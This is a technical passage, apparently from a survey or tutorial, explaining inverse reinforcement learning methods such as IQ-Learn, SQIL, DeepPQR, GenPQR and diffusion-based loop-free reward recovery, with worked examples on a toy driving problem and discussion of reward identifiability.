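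A similar agent trained on the true, handwritten reward did much worse with the same number of samples and iterations. Kalweit and colleagues conclude that the learned reward speeds up learning because it includes long-term information. On the two-state road, for example, the true reward is the same for both actions in a state, so an agent has to look ahead to choose. The recovered reward is 0.45 for the right action and −0.45 for the wrong one, so the agent can choose using the immediate reward alone.

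This helps training, but such a reward contains the expert's solution to the old traffic as well as the expert's goals. The expert's true reward was available in this test, but the results compare only speeds, rule violations and state values, so they don't show how similar the recovered reward was to the true one.

### One objective over Q-functions

IQ-Learn goes back to the soft model and to the maximum-entropy problem, which Garg and colleagues write as

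max over r, min over π of: E_expert[ r ] − E_π[ r ] − H(π) − ψ(r)

The averages are over time steps, with weights that discount later steps and sum to 1. H(π) is the policy's discounted entropy, and ψ is a penalty on the reward. The inner minimisation is the inner loop of earlier methods, because the minimising policy collects the most reward and entropy. The outer maximisation finds the reward under which the expert does best compared with that policy. Solving the problem directly means training a reward and a policy against each other.

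Garg and colleagues first replace the reward with a Q-function. For a fixed policy π, their inverse soft Bellman operator is

(T^π Q)(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[ V^π(s′) ]

where V^π(s) is the average of Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) over the policy's actions. They prove that this operator pairs every Q-function with exactly one reward and every reward with exactly one Q-function. A search over Q-functions therefore covers every possible reward.

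For a given Q, the solution to the inner problem is the soft-optimal policy from the previous section, π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V is the soft value. Evaluating this formula replaces the full run of reinforcement learning needed to find the best policy for a reward.

The learner's average then simplifies. Its reward plus its entropy comes to V(s) − γV(s′) at each step, on average, and these terms cancel as they did in the likelihood, leaving only the starting state. The whole problem becomes the maximisation of

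J(Q) = E_expert[ φ( Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)] ) ] − (1 − γ) · E[ V(s₀) ]

The expression inside φ is the implicit reward, which the program computes from Q as needed instead of storing it in a separate network. The penalty that Garg and colleagues use most gives φ(x) = x − c·x², where c sets the strength of a squared penalty on the implicit reward of the expert's steps. When c = 0, the objective is the likelihood from the previous section, up to a constant factor, with the reward expressed through Q.

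### Where concavity stops

Garg and colleagues prove that J is concave in Q, so a search that moves uphill cannot get stuck at a local optimum. The implicit reward is concave in Q because it subtracts the soft value, which is convex in Q. Applying φ preserves this concavity as long as φ is concave and never decreases.

The squared penalty breaks this last condition because x − c·x² rises only until x reaches 1/(2c), then falls. With c at ½, the proof covers only Q-functions whose implicit rewards don't exceed 1. Garg and colleagues show that the solution still exists, is unique and lies inside this region, but they acknowledge that the objective is less well behaved outside it. An untrained network may start outside the region.

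Using a neural network for Q removes the guarantee even there. J is concave in the Q-values, but training changes the weights, and the Q-values don't depend linearly on them. Suppose a network's only output is the product of two weights, and the objective is −(Q − 1)², which is concave in Q. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both reach the maximum of 0, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the objective is −1, which is impossible for a function that is concave in the weights. Kang also notes that a related objective is generally non-convex in the network's weights. The objective is therefore concave in the trained parameters when Q is a table or is linear in fixed features. With a deep network, it still helps to train one function instead of two competing ones, but training may end at a local optimum.

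### The update for discrete actions

One training step looks much like a step of a DQN:

1. Draw a batch of the expert's transitions and an equal batch of the learner's from the replay buffer.
2. Compute the soft values V(s) and V(s′) from the network's outputs.
3. For each of the expert's transitions, compute the implicit reward x = Q(s, a) − γV(s′).
4. Adjust the weights to increase the average of x − c·x² over the expert's batch, minus the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over both batches.

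The learner then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q) and stores the new transitions. Garg and colleagues estimate that the change to an existing soft DQN takes about 15 lines of code.

Suppose the expert takes the first of two actions in a state where the Q-values are 2 and 1, and reaches a state where both Q-values are 1. The soft values of the two states are 2.31 and 1.69. With γ = 0.9, the implicit reward is 2 − 0.9 × 1.69 = 0.48, and V(s) − γV(s′) is 0.79. The update tends to raise the value of the chosen action and lower the soft value of the state, which together make the expert's choice more probable.

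The second average in step 4 replaces the starting-state term in J. The two are equal for data from any policy when later steps are discounted, and Garg and colleagues found that using starting states alone led to overfitting. However, a replay buffer usually samples late steps as often as early ones, so the terms don't cancel completely. With γ at 0.9, the update pushes the value of a state in the middle of the learner's drive down with weight 1 and up with weight 0.9, so it lowers the value of states that the learner visits. In the offline setting, the program uses the expert's transitions for both averages, so it no longer lowers the value of the learner's states in this way.

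Step 3 also uses one observed next state, while J contains an average over all possible next states. On average, this leaves the linear part of φ unchanged, but Kang shows that it adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the square. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and an action with a Q-value of 4.5 leads to a state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its implicit reward is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so it should incur no penalty. But each sample gives either 4.5 or −4.5, whose square is 20.25. The penalty therefore applies to uncertain outcomes as well as large rewards. The extra term disappears when every action has only one possible outcome.

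On a small grid, IQ-Learn recovered rewards very similar to those of the classical maximum entropy method in less than a third of the time. Garg and colleagues also report near-expert scores on several Atari games and rewards that correlate with the true ones, although the recovered rewards depend on the environment's transitions. The approach is still in use, and *RIZE* (2025), another imitation method, includes the same operator and squared penalty in its background.

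### What the penalty decides

Without the penalty, J simplifies to the average of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the expert's steps, which is the average log-probability of the expert's actions. IQ-Learn would then be ordinary imitation and would not use the transitions. Adding any function of the state to Q would not change J, because V would change by the same amount. Kang concludes that the penalty alone selects one reward from all those that fit, so the selection comes from a preference built into the method rather than from the data. Knowing the true reward of one action in each state would determine the rest, but that information isn't in the demonstrations.

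In the state with the 80/20 choice and nothing afterwards, each method gives a different answer:

| Method | Reward, common action | Reward, rare action | Learner takes common action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.69 | −0.69 | 80% |
| Inverse Q-learning, starting from zero | 1.11 | −0.28 | 80% |
| IQ-Learn, c close to 0 | 0.28 | −1.11 | 80% |
| IQ-Learn, c = ½ | 0.15 | −0.60 | 68% |

The first three rows have the same difference of 1.39 and the same behaviour. In the last row, the penalty shrinks the rewards so much that the learner acts more randomly than the expert. A weak penalty keeps the imitation accurate but does less to hold the Q-values down.

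Garg and colleagues also derive the implicit reward at the optimum. For the squared penalty, it equals 1/(2c) times one minus the ratio of the learner's frequency to the expert's. In the last row this gives 1 − 0.68/0.8 = 0.15 for the common action. The reward therefore measures how far the learner falls short of the expert on that action, much like the weights in Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. The reward doesn't reach zero because the entropy term always draws the learner towards more random behaviour than the expert's.

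Because the penalty depends on the value of the next state, it links states the expert visited to others nearby. Garg and colleagues tested this in a 100-step task where one action leads half the time to a state missing from the single demonstration. The correct action in that state leads back to one the demonstration includes. Plain imitation scored 54, while IQ-Learn with access to the environment scored the maximum of 100.

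### SQIL: fixed rewards instead of learned ones

Completing the square shows what the penalty does to the expert's steps. The function x − c·x² is a constant minus c·(x − 1/(2c))², so increasing it pulls the implicit reward towards 1/(2c), which is 1 when c is ½. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, had already trained a soft Q-network towards such a target by simply choosing the number. Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) stores the demonstrations in the replay buffer with a reward of 1, stores everything the learner does with a reward of 0, and draws half of each batch from each source. The loss is the sum of two averages:

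E_expert[ ( Q(s, a) − 1 − γV(s′) )² ] + E_learner[ ( Q(s, a) − γV(s′) )² ]

The Bellman updates then spread value from demonstrated states to nearby states. If we ignore the entropy bonus and set γ to 0.9, a driver who follows the demonstrations forever collects a discounted return of 10. A state one step away from the demonstrated route has a value of 9, and a state two steps away has a value of 8.1, so a learner that has left the route prefers actions that lead back to it.

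Reddy and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing, by starting the craft in a position that never occurs in the demonstrations. The table gives the success rates. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a classifier to tell the learner from the expert and uses its output as the reward.

| Method | Usual start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 93% | 7% |
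| GAIL | 93% | 67% |
| SQIL | 88% | 89% |
| SQIL without the learner's data | 87% | 12% |
| SQIL with γ = 0 | 84% | 41% |
| SQIL with data from random actions | 82% | 47% |
| Imitation with a reward penalty | 89% | 66% |

SQIL had no advantage over copying the expert from the usual start. It needed both the learner's own experience and a discount factor above zero when it began from the new one, which fits the explanation that value spreads back from the demonstrations. IQ-Learn also depended on the learner's own experience in a similar test. Its lander tended to fly off the screen when trained offline, but learned to move to the middle and land when it had access to the simulator.

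The last row of the table comes from a theoretical result. Reddy and colleagues show that SQIL's gradient matches that of plain imitation with a squared penalty on the implicit reward, except for a term that lowers the soft value of the starting state. They expected the two methods to perform alike and were surprised by the gap of 23 percentage points.

SQIL doesn't recover a reward, and Reddy and colleagues leave that to future work. The reward it assigns to a step depends on who took it, not on how good it was. As the learner improves, it copies more of the expert's actions, and these are stored with a reward of 0, so the same action in the same state appears with both labels. Splitting each batch evenly between expert and learner steps keeps the average reward for copying the expert from falling below ½, and Reddy and colleagues stop training when the loss reaches its minimum. Garg and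 colleagues object that the method has no unique point to converge to, because the effective reward shifts with the sampling.

In practice, IQ-Learn is closer to SQIL than the two derivations suggest. In its derivation, IQ-Learn penalises only the rewards of the expert's steps, but on continuous control tasks Garg and colleagues also penalised those of the learner's steps to make training more stable. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) prove in *LS-IQ* that with this change the Q-function is fitted to fixed rewards, as in SQIL. If the penalty weighs both sources equally and c is 1, the target rewards are 1 for the expert's steps and −1 for the learner's. Halving c doubles both targets, so the designer sets the scale of the Q-function by choosing c.

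The change also invalidates one step of the derivation, because the penalty now depends on which states the learner visits, and choosing actions in proportion to exp(Q) no longer solves the inner problem exactly. Al-Hafez and colleagues restore the exact solution by training an additional network to estimate the learner's future penalties.

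## Recovering the reward in separate supervised stages

Deep inverse Q-learning and IQ-Learn have no inner loop, but their targets still change during training. Some newer methods train each part only once. They fit the expert's policy, then its soft values, and then compute the reward from the Bellman equation. Each stage uses the frozen output of the one before, which makes training simple, but later stages cannot correct an early mistake.

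### The expert's policy already gives a reward

For an expert who follows the soft model, the easiest reward to find is the log-probability of the expert's own actions:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

The exponentials of these rewards are the action probabilities, which add up to 1, so every state has a soft value of log 1 = 0. Since the future value is always 0, the soft-optimal agent picks actions in proportion to exp(r), which equals π. On the two-state road, where the driver picks the better action 71 per cent of the time, this reward is −0.34 for the better action in each state and −1.24 for the worse one.

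*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds on this starting point. Any other reward that explains the same behaviour has the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[ V(s′) ]

where V can be any function of the state. This is reward shaping again. Finding π is ordinary classification, which leaves one unknown number per state, V(s).

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that using log π as the reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies as using the true reward. Comparing policies in the same environment therefore doesn't require that number, but interpreting the reward or reusing it elsewhere does.

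### Anchor actions

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) supplies the number by assuming that the researcher already knows the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. The anchor action is often doing nothing, with a reward of zero.

In the soft model, log π equals Q − V, so the value of a state is the anchor's Q-value minus the log of its probability. Substituting this into the Bellman equation, with a₀ for the anchor, gives

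Q(s, a₀) = r(s, a₀) + γ · E[ Q(s′, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s′) ]

The only unknown is the anchor's Q-function. There is no maximum over actions, so this is as easy as solving a decision process with a single action. The method, DeepPQR, takes its name from the order of its steps (policy, Q-function, reward):

1. Estimate the expert's policy. Geng and colleagues use adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL, but keep only its policy and discard its reward.
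2. Train a network for the anchor's Q-function on the steps where the expert took the anchor action.
3. Get the Q-value of every other action a by adding log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s).
4. Train another network to predict the soft value of the next state, and subtract γ times that value from Q.

We use keeping the lane as the anchor in the two-state road example. The table shows the rewards that result from a correct and an incorrect assumption about the anchor.

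| Assumption | Open, keep lane | Open, change lane | Blocked, keep lane | Blocked, change lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (log π) | −0.34 | −1.24 | −1.24 | −0.34 |
| Keeping lane earns 1 if open, 0 if blocked | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping lane always earns 0 | 0 | −9 | 0 | 9 |

The correct assumption recovers the true reward exactly. The incorrect one sounds as reasonable and reproduces the driving equally well, but it can give wrong predictions when traffic changes. Suppose slow cars start pulling over, so that half of the time the lane clears while the driver waits. Under the true reward, a driver behind a slow car would change lanes 60 per cent of the time, but the prediction under the incorrect assumption (last row) is 99 per cent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

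### The same model in economics

Economists use anchors in dynamic discrete choice models, which infer preferences from sequences of decisions. In these models, each action has a modelled reward plus a temporary extra that the person can see and the researcher cannot, and the person takes the action with the highest total. On the two-state road, pulling out from behind the slow car is worth 0.9 more than staying, but 29 per cent of the time the unseen extras outweigh this difference and the driver stays.

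If the extras are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, then the choice probabilities are proportional to exp(Q), and the average value of the best option is the log of the sum of exp(Q). These are the soft model's equations, and its entropy bonus equals the average value of the unseen extras. Rawat and Rust prefer the economic reading, since it isn't clear why a person would value randomness for its own sake.

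An anchor is most believable when it follows from the economic setting. In one of the paper's examples, people pay to read serial fiction one episode at a time. A reader who stops for good gets nothing further from the series, so the reward for leaving and the value of everything after it are both zero.

Geng and colleagues applied DeepPQR to 11 airlines choosing which of 1,770 routes between US metropolitan areas to enter, with staying out as the zero-reward anchor. For American Airlines, the five routes with the highest estimated reward all involved Dallas, its largest hub. They then raised the number of non-stop competitors on each route from five to nine in the model. Most airlines became less likely to enter, as expected, but American Airlines became more likely to. Geng and colleagues suspect that a factor is missing from the data, a problem that a correct anchor does not fix. Strong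 demand, for instance, would attract American and its competitors to the same routes.

They also tested DeepPQR where its assumptions fail. When the true reward depended only on the state, so that no action earned zero everywhere, a method designed for state-only rewards did better. DeepPQR also requires the expert's level of randomness as an input. If the anchor action's reward is zero, the recovered rewards are proportional to the assumed level, so a researcher who assumes 1 when the true level is 0.1 gets rewards ten times too large.

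### GenPQR: one classifier and a few regressions

The 2025 paper generalises DeepPQR, hence the name GenPQR. Instead of fixing the reward of one action, the researcher fixes an average in each state:

Σ μ(a | s) · r(s, a) = g(s), summed over the actions a

The reference policy μ says how much each action counts in the average, and g is the value the average must take. If μ always picks the same action, this is an anchor. If μ is uniform and g is zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero. Any choice of μ and g selects exactly one reward from all those that fit. The algorithm has three steps:

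1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action, and take the logs of its probabilities, û(s, a).
2. Treat û(s, a) − g(s) as a reward and estimate the Q-function of the policy μ under it.
3. Compute the recovered reward as Q(s, a) minus the μ-average of Q in that state, plus g(s).

Step 2, fitted Q-evaluation, regresses Q(s, a) on the targets û(s, a) − g(s) + γ · Σ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′), then recomputes the targets with the new Q and repeats. The neural-network experiments repeat this eight times. Like the successor-feature network's target, these targets average over the next actions, so they avoid the overestimates that a DQN produces on offline data by taking the maximum over next actions.

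DeepPQR fits its anchor Q-function only to steps where the expert took the anchor action. GenPQR uses every step and needs no separate reward network. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares the two methods' mean squared error against the true reward on a simulated task with five actions and ten-step demonstrations. Both methods are given the same AIRL policy.

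| Demonstrations | Steps with the anchor action | DeepPQR error | GenPQR error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR has a large advantage over DeepPQR only when anchor steps are scarce. Increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 also reduced the number of anchor steps, from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error then rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

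The first stage affected the error more than the choice between the two methods. In another test with 1,000 demonstrations, DeepPQR had an error of 0.79 and GenPQR 0.63 when both used the same AIRL policy. Replacing AIRL with a plain classifier reduced GenPQR's error to 0.37 and its running time by more than 80 per cent. The regression method also mattered, since boosted decision trees in step 2 gave an error of 1.07 with either policy. All these results come from favourable conditions, because the simulated expert follows the soft model exactly and the anchor's true reward is zero.

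The more general normalisation also lets a second dataset replace the anchor. Suppose one set of hospital records shows treatments but not how well they worked, and another shows results but not treatments. If both come from doctors who follow the same policy, the average result for each kind of patient is the average reward under that policy, so it can serve as g, with the doctors' policy as μ. In a simulation with 20 actions, 100 extra trajectories of this kind gave no improvement over the anchor, but with 5,000, GenPQR's error fell from 0.44 to 0.21.

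### How a classification error grows

The paper bounds GenPQR's reward error in terms of the errors of its two stages:

reward error ≤ √C · [ Q error + (1 + γ√D / (1 − γ)) · policy error ]

C is the largest ratio of the reference policy's probability of an action to the expert's. An anchor action that the expert takes 1 per cent of the time makes C equal to 100, which multiplies both errors by 10. D measures how well the data cover the states and actions that matter for the reference policy. Even with perfect coverage, where C and D are both 1, the policy error is multiplied by 10 when γ is 0.9 and by 100 when γ is 0.99.

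The two-state road shows why. Suppose the classifier estimates that the driver stays on open road 75 per cent of the time instead of 71, and gets everything else right. With the correct anchor, the recovered reward for leaving the open lane falls from 1 to 0.32. The reward for pulling out from behind the slow car rises from 0 to 0.48, although the classifier made no mistake in that state. The error recurs at every future step on open road, so it accumulates in the value of that state and affects the recovered reward for every action that leads there.

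The bound measures policy error in log-probabilities, so estimating 0.5 per cent for an action that the expert takes 1 per cent of the time is as bad as estimating 25 per cent for one taken 50 per cent of the time. Recovering a reward is therefore hardest when the expert hardly ever errs, because the estimated reward of the other actions then depends on a few mistakes. DeepPQR's bound uses the largest log-probability error over all states and actions, which is stricter than the average over the data in GenPQR's bound. The average is also closer to what a classifier minimises.

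Economists have dealt with this problem since Hotz and Miller introduced two-stage estimates in 1993, and Rawat and Rust describe several remedies. Adusumilli and Eckardt add a third stage that adjusts the estimating equations so that small first-stage errors nearly cancel. Aguirregabiria and Mira use the estimated reward to compute a better policy, then estimate the reward again from that policy, and repeat. This improves the estimate but reintroduces a loop. GLADIUS, a method from 2025, skips the separate policy estimate and fits the expert's choices and the Bellman equation together. It uses one network for Q and another for the expected value of the next state, but it has to train the two against each other and still needs an anchor.

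### Using the gradient of a diffusion policy

A classifier works only with a list of actions, so it doesn't suit a robot arm, whose actions are continuous. GenPQR can use an estimated probability density instead. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, by Yang Chen and colleagues, uses only the slope of the density, without estimating the density itself.

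The slope comes from a diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by removing noise step by step. During training, the program adds random noise to the expert's actions and the network learns to predict the noise. The prediction also estimates the gradient of log π(a | s) with respect to the action, which is the direction to change an action to make it more probable. Since log π is Q − V, and V doesn't depend on the action, this gradient is also the gradient of the soft Q-function.

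Suppose a driver's steering angle in some state is normally distributed around 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. At 12 degrees, the gradient of the log-probability is −(12 − 10)/2² = −0.5, so the Q-value falls at a rate of half a point per degree. Knowing this slope at every angle gives the shape of the Q-function in that state but not its height. The method has three stages:

1. Train a Q-network whose gradient matches the diffusion policy's, then a second network for the soft value V.
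2. Train a third network for the missing height in each state, which Chen and colleagues call the offset, and fit V again.
3. Train a reward network to output Q(s, a) − γV(s′), after clipping extreme values.

The offset is the missing number for each state that an anchor supplies. Chen and colleagues have no anchor, so they choose the offsets that minimize the squared rewards, with a light penalty on the offsets. They also require Q to be zero in terminal states, where the task is over.

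Terminal states fix the offset only where the task has already ended, so they help less than they seem to. In the previous section's 80/20 choice, both actions end the task, but their rewards are still known only up to a shared constant. If we ignore the light penalty and choose the constant that minimizes the sum of squared rewards over the expert's steps, the rewards are 0.28 and −1.11, the same as IQ-Learn gives with a very weak penalty. Adding an equal number of steps with random actions changes them to 0.49 and −0.90, so the recovered reward depends on the mixture of data. If a recording stops because time ran out, treating its last state as terminal would wrongly set all later reward to zero.

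### Running times and quality

Chen and colleagues compared the method with eight others on three mazes, a robot arm doing kitchen tasks, a robot pushing a T-shaped block, and a robot hand turning a pen. The table gives training times in hours, including the time to train the diffusion policy.

| Task | Loop-free method | Fastest rival | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 | 6.88 |
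| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 | 10.10 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 | 10.88 |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 | 13.72 |
| Block pushing | 0.62 | 1.57 | 8.55 |
| Pen | 1.71 | 3.79 | 14.88 |

The method was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing method and 6 to 16 times as fast as IQ-Learn. Some of the competing methods were offline too, so the speedup doesn't come only from avoiding a simulator. But the times measure how long each method took to process the same number of steps, not to reach the same quality. They also seem to leave out the reinforcement learning needed to turn the finished reward into a policy, whereas IQ-Learn produces a policy as it trains. Someone who only wants to imitate the expert could stop after training the diffusion policy.

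To test the rewards, Chen and colleagues trained a new policy on each one with soft actor-critic. With the default settings, the policy succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts in the small maze, but only 39 per cent in the medium one and 31 per cent in the large one. They report that these results were the best or close to the best on most tasks, and the rewards also correlated well with the true ones. The method's speed therefore did not reduce quality relative to its rivals.

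Leaving out the offset made the results worse on every task, which confirms that the shape of the Q-function isn't enough. Performance also fell with half of the demonstrations, and fell further with a quarter. The full datasets had 2,000 demonstrations for each maze, 200 each for the block and the pen, and only 19 for the kitchen. The method learns the slope of the Q-function only near recorded actions, so fewer demonstrations leave larger gaps with no information.

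### When the gradient is wrong

The gradients of log π and Q are equal only if the expert is exactly soft-optimal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify how the experts in the robot datasets chose their actions. One part of their training loss also conflicts with this assumption, because it requires each recorded action to have a Q-value at least 1 higher than those of slightly altered actions. A soft-optimal driver who prefers 10 degrees will sometimes steer 12, and the loss then favours 12 over 10. In the small maze, halving this margin of 1 cut success from 98 per cent to 57 per cent, and doubling it cut success to 61 per cent.

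The diffusion policy also learns the gradient for noisy actions, which matches the expert's only when the noise is small. In the steering example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 doubles the variance and halves the slope at 12 degrees from −0.5 to −0.25. If the expert always steers 10 degrees, all the spread comes from the added noise, so the slope depends on the training settings and not on how much the expert dislikes 12 degrees. In the small maze, multiplying the noise by four reduced success from 98 to 87 per cent, and multiplying the noise by eight reduced success to 68 per cent.

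Chen and colleagues describe the method as fully offline, and training does not require contact with the environment. But it uses a second dataset besides the demonstrations, collected by a reference policy that may act at random. Fitting V needs only random actions, which a program can sample without executing them. The offset and reward stages also use what happened after each action, so someone must have run the reference policy beforehand. This is easy in a simulated maze, but hospitals don't have records of treatments chosen at random.

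The choice of reference policy also affects the result. The method models the expert's behaviour as a departure from the reference, and an unknown reference can't be separated from the reward using demonstrations alone. In tests on three simulated walking and swimming robots, a random reference gave better results on two, and a reference based on an untrained policy network gave better results on the third.

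Chen and colleagues also replaced the diffusion policy with one trained by flow matching, a related way to generate actions from noise, and left the later stages unchanged. With the same number of training passes, the recovered rewards were generally worse. They attribute this to less accurate gradients, which distort the Q-function and then the reward. The later stages could not detect this error because they take the Q-network's slopes as given and adjust only its height in each state.

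## What the recovered reward means and how to test it

### Solver error becomes reward error

Errors in the loop-free method's diffusion policy become errors in the recovered reward, as do solver errors in methods with an inner loop. In the projection algorithm, the reward weights are the expert's feature expectation minus that of the learner's mixture of policies. When the learner collects too little of a feature, the weight on that feature goes up, whether the earlier weights were wrong or the DQN failed to maximise the reward they defined.

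In the three-lane example, the expert's feature expectation is (3, 2) for the left and right lanes. After one round, the mixture is at (3, 0) and the weights are (0, 2), which reward only the right lane. An exact solver returns the policy that always stays right, at (0, 5), and the next weights are (0.88, 0.53). Now suppose a DQN trains badly in this round and its policy reaches only (0, 1) because the car keeps drifting out of the right lane. The projection then moves the mixture a fifth of the way towards this policy, to (2.4, 0.2), and the next weights are (0.6, 1.8). The left lane has the larger weight with the exact solver, by about 5 to 3, but the right lane has the larger weight with the DQN, by 3 to 1. The demonstrations are the same, so the apparent change in the expert's preference comes entirely from the DQN.

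One bad round does little lasting harm. If the DQN finds the always-right policy at the next attempt, the weights become (1.2, 0.6), and the left lane again has the higher weight. The harm is greater if the DQN never gets beyond (0, 1), because the weights then settle near (0.31, 1.54). At that ratio of 1 to 5, the DQN's good left-lane policy and its poor right-lane policy earn the same total reward.

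The likelihood gradient has the same weakness. On the two-state road, where the expert picks the better action 71 per cent of the time, the reward for open road should settle at 1. Suppose the solver's Q-values for the two actions always differ by half as much as they should. The learner then matches the expert only when the reward reaches 2. The two errors cancel, so the learner's behaviour looks perfect, but an accurate solver given this reward would pick the better action 86 per cent of the time.

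Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* that each reward update fits the demonstrations at least as well as the one before, but the proof assumes that the reinforcement learning problem is solved exactly for every reward. Their practical version replaces the exact solution with several rounds of soft actor-critic.

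### Implicit rewards and changed transitions

IQ-Learn computes its reward as Q(s, a) − γV(s′), so the reward for an action depends on where the action leads. Suppose its Q-network has learned the true values for the two-state road, with γ = 0.9. Changing lanes on open road has a Q-value of 9.1 and puts the car behind a slow one, in a state worth 9, so the implicit reward is 9.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 1. If the road then gains another lane and the same lane change leads to more open road, worth 10, the formula gives 9.1 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.1. The driver's real reward for the step is still 1, because the step begins on open road. An agent trained on the implicit reward would therefore avoid a lane change that doesn't lower the driver's real reward.

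Garg and colleagues suggest training a separate reward network on the implicit rewards. That network would keep the old value of 1 for the lane change. This is correct here only because the example assumed the true Q-values, which demonstrations don't determine. The least-squares reward from inverse Q-learning, 0.45 for the right action and −0.45 for the wrong one, fits the driving on the old road just as well. On the wider road, an agent with this reward would keep its lane 71 per cent of the time, although the true reward makes the two actions equally good. A separate network keeps the rewards fixed when the road changes, but they still depend on the old road's transitions.

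A Q-network can also be accurate enough to drive with and still give an inaccurate reward, because subtracting two large values magnifies small errors. If every Q-value is off by at most 0.2, about 2 per cent, the better action still has the higher value, because the gap between the two actions is 0.9. But the implicit reward can be off by 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38, more than a third of the difference between open road and a blocked lane.

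Chen, Zou and colleagues prefer explicit rewards because implicit ones mix the reward with the transitions. As a test, they learned a reward in a simulated lunar lander, added wind, and used the same reward to train a policy in the windy version. The policy generally landed well, with some failures. They report this test only for their own method, so it isn't evidence that an implicit reward would have done worse.

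### Rewards that depend only on the state

A stricter design leaves the action out of the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained rewards in a small maze where a simulated point had to reach a goal, and then moved the walls. The point consistently reached the goal only when they used their method, AIRL, with a reward that depended on the state alone. With rewards that also depended on the action, the point took the old route, which was now blocked. Those rewards were explicit too, so an explicit reward network is not enough for transfer.

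Leaving the action out of the reward helps because shaping usually adds different amounts for different actions. On the two-state road, keeping the lane and changing lanes lead to different states. Shaping can add the same amount for both actions only if the shaping function has the same value in both states, in which case it just adds a constant to the reward. The driver's 71 per cent means that the actions' Q-values differ by 0.9. Dividing by the discount factor of 0.9 shows that the values of the two states differ by 1, so their rewards must also differ by 1. Any pair of rewards with that gap fits, such as 1 and 0 or 101 and 100.

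Some environments still leave a state-only reward undetermined. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao and colleagues call two states linked if both can be reached by actions from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. When each action has only one possible outcome, the demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. A driver who alternates between morning and evening shifts breaks this condition, because no single state leads to both a morning and an evening. When γ is 0.9, adding 0.9 to every morning's reward and subtracting 1 from every evening's doesn't change behaviour, because each morning's gain cancels the discounted loss that follows.

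Cao and colleagues also correct an earlier version of this condition by Fu and colleagues, which is unclear about what it requires of the actions. A driver with only one available action reveals nothing about the reward, however well linked the states are. When outcomes are uncertain, the corrected result requires each state to have at least as many sufficiently different actions as it has possible next states.

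The data can sometimes show that a state-only reward is the wrong choice. If the driver picked the better action 71 per cent of the time on open road and 86 per cent of the time behind a slow car, the two state values would have to be 1 apart to fit the first figure and 2 apart to fit the second, so no state-only reward could fit both. Such conflicts are harder to notice with many states and a flexible network. If a driver dislikes sharp steering, the reward depends on the action, and a state-only network can represent this only by giving lower rewards to places where drivers often steer sharply.

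### What a second environment adds

When rewards can depend on the action, the expert's behaviour in one environment can never fully determine them. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for the value of each state. The two-state road has four rewards, and the behaviour there supplies two numbers. More recordings would make those two numbers more precise but would not add a third. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves the equivalent result for continuous states and actions.

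Observing a second driver with the same reward but a different discount factor can supply the missing information about the reward. Suppose this driver is less patient, with γ at 0.5. Under the true reward, the two actions' Q-values differ by 0.5 instead of 0.9, so the driver picks the better action 62 per cent of the time. The least-squares reward still predicts 71 per cent. Only the true reward, or the true reward plus a constant, fits both drivers' behaviour.

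*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a check that a program can run before anyone collects data. Because both experts share one reward, their unknown state values, one per expert in each state, must satisfy a set of linear equations. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank one less than its number of columns. For the two-state road with these discount factors, the matrix has four columns and rank three, so it passes.

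The recovered reward can still be inaccurate even if the check passes. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations also need to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated behaviour don't become large errors in the reward. If the second driver's discount factor were 0.89, the matrix would still have rank three, but the true reward would predict 70.9 per cent and the least-squares reward 71.1. It would take about 200,000 observed choices to tell these two predictions apart with reasonable confidence.

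Identifying the reward also requires knowing the experts' discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested a grid of discount-factor pairs on a toy problem with two experts. For every pair, including wrong ones, some reward reproduced both experts' behaviour exactly, so a perfect fit to two experts is no evidence that the assumed discount factors are right. About 40 per cent of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

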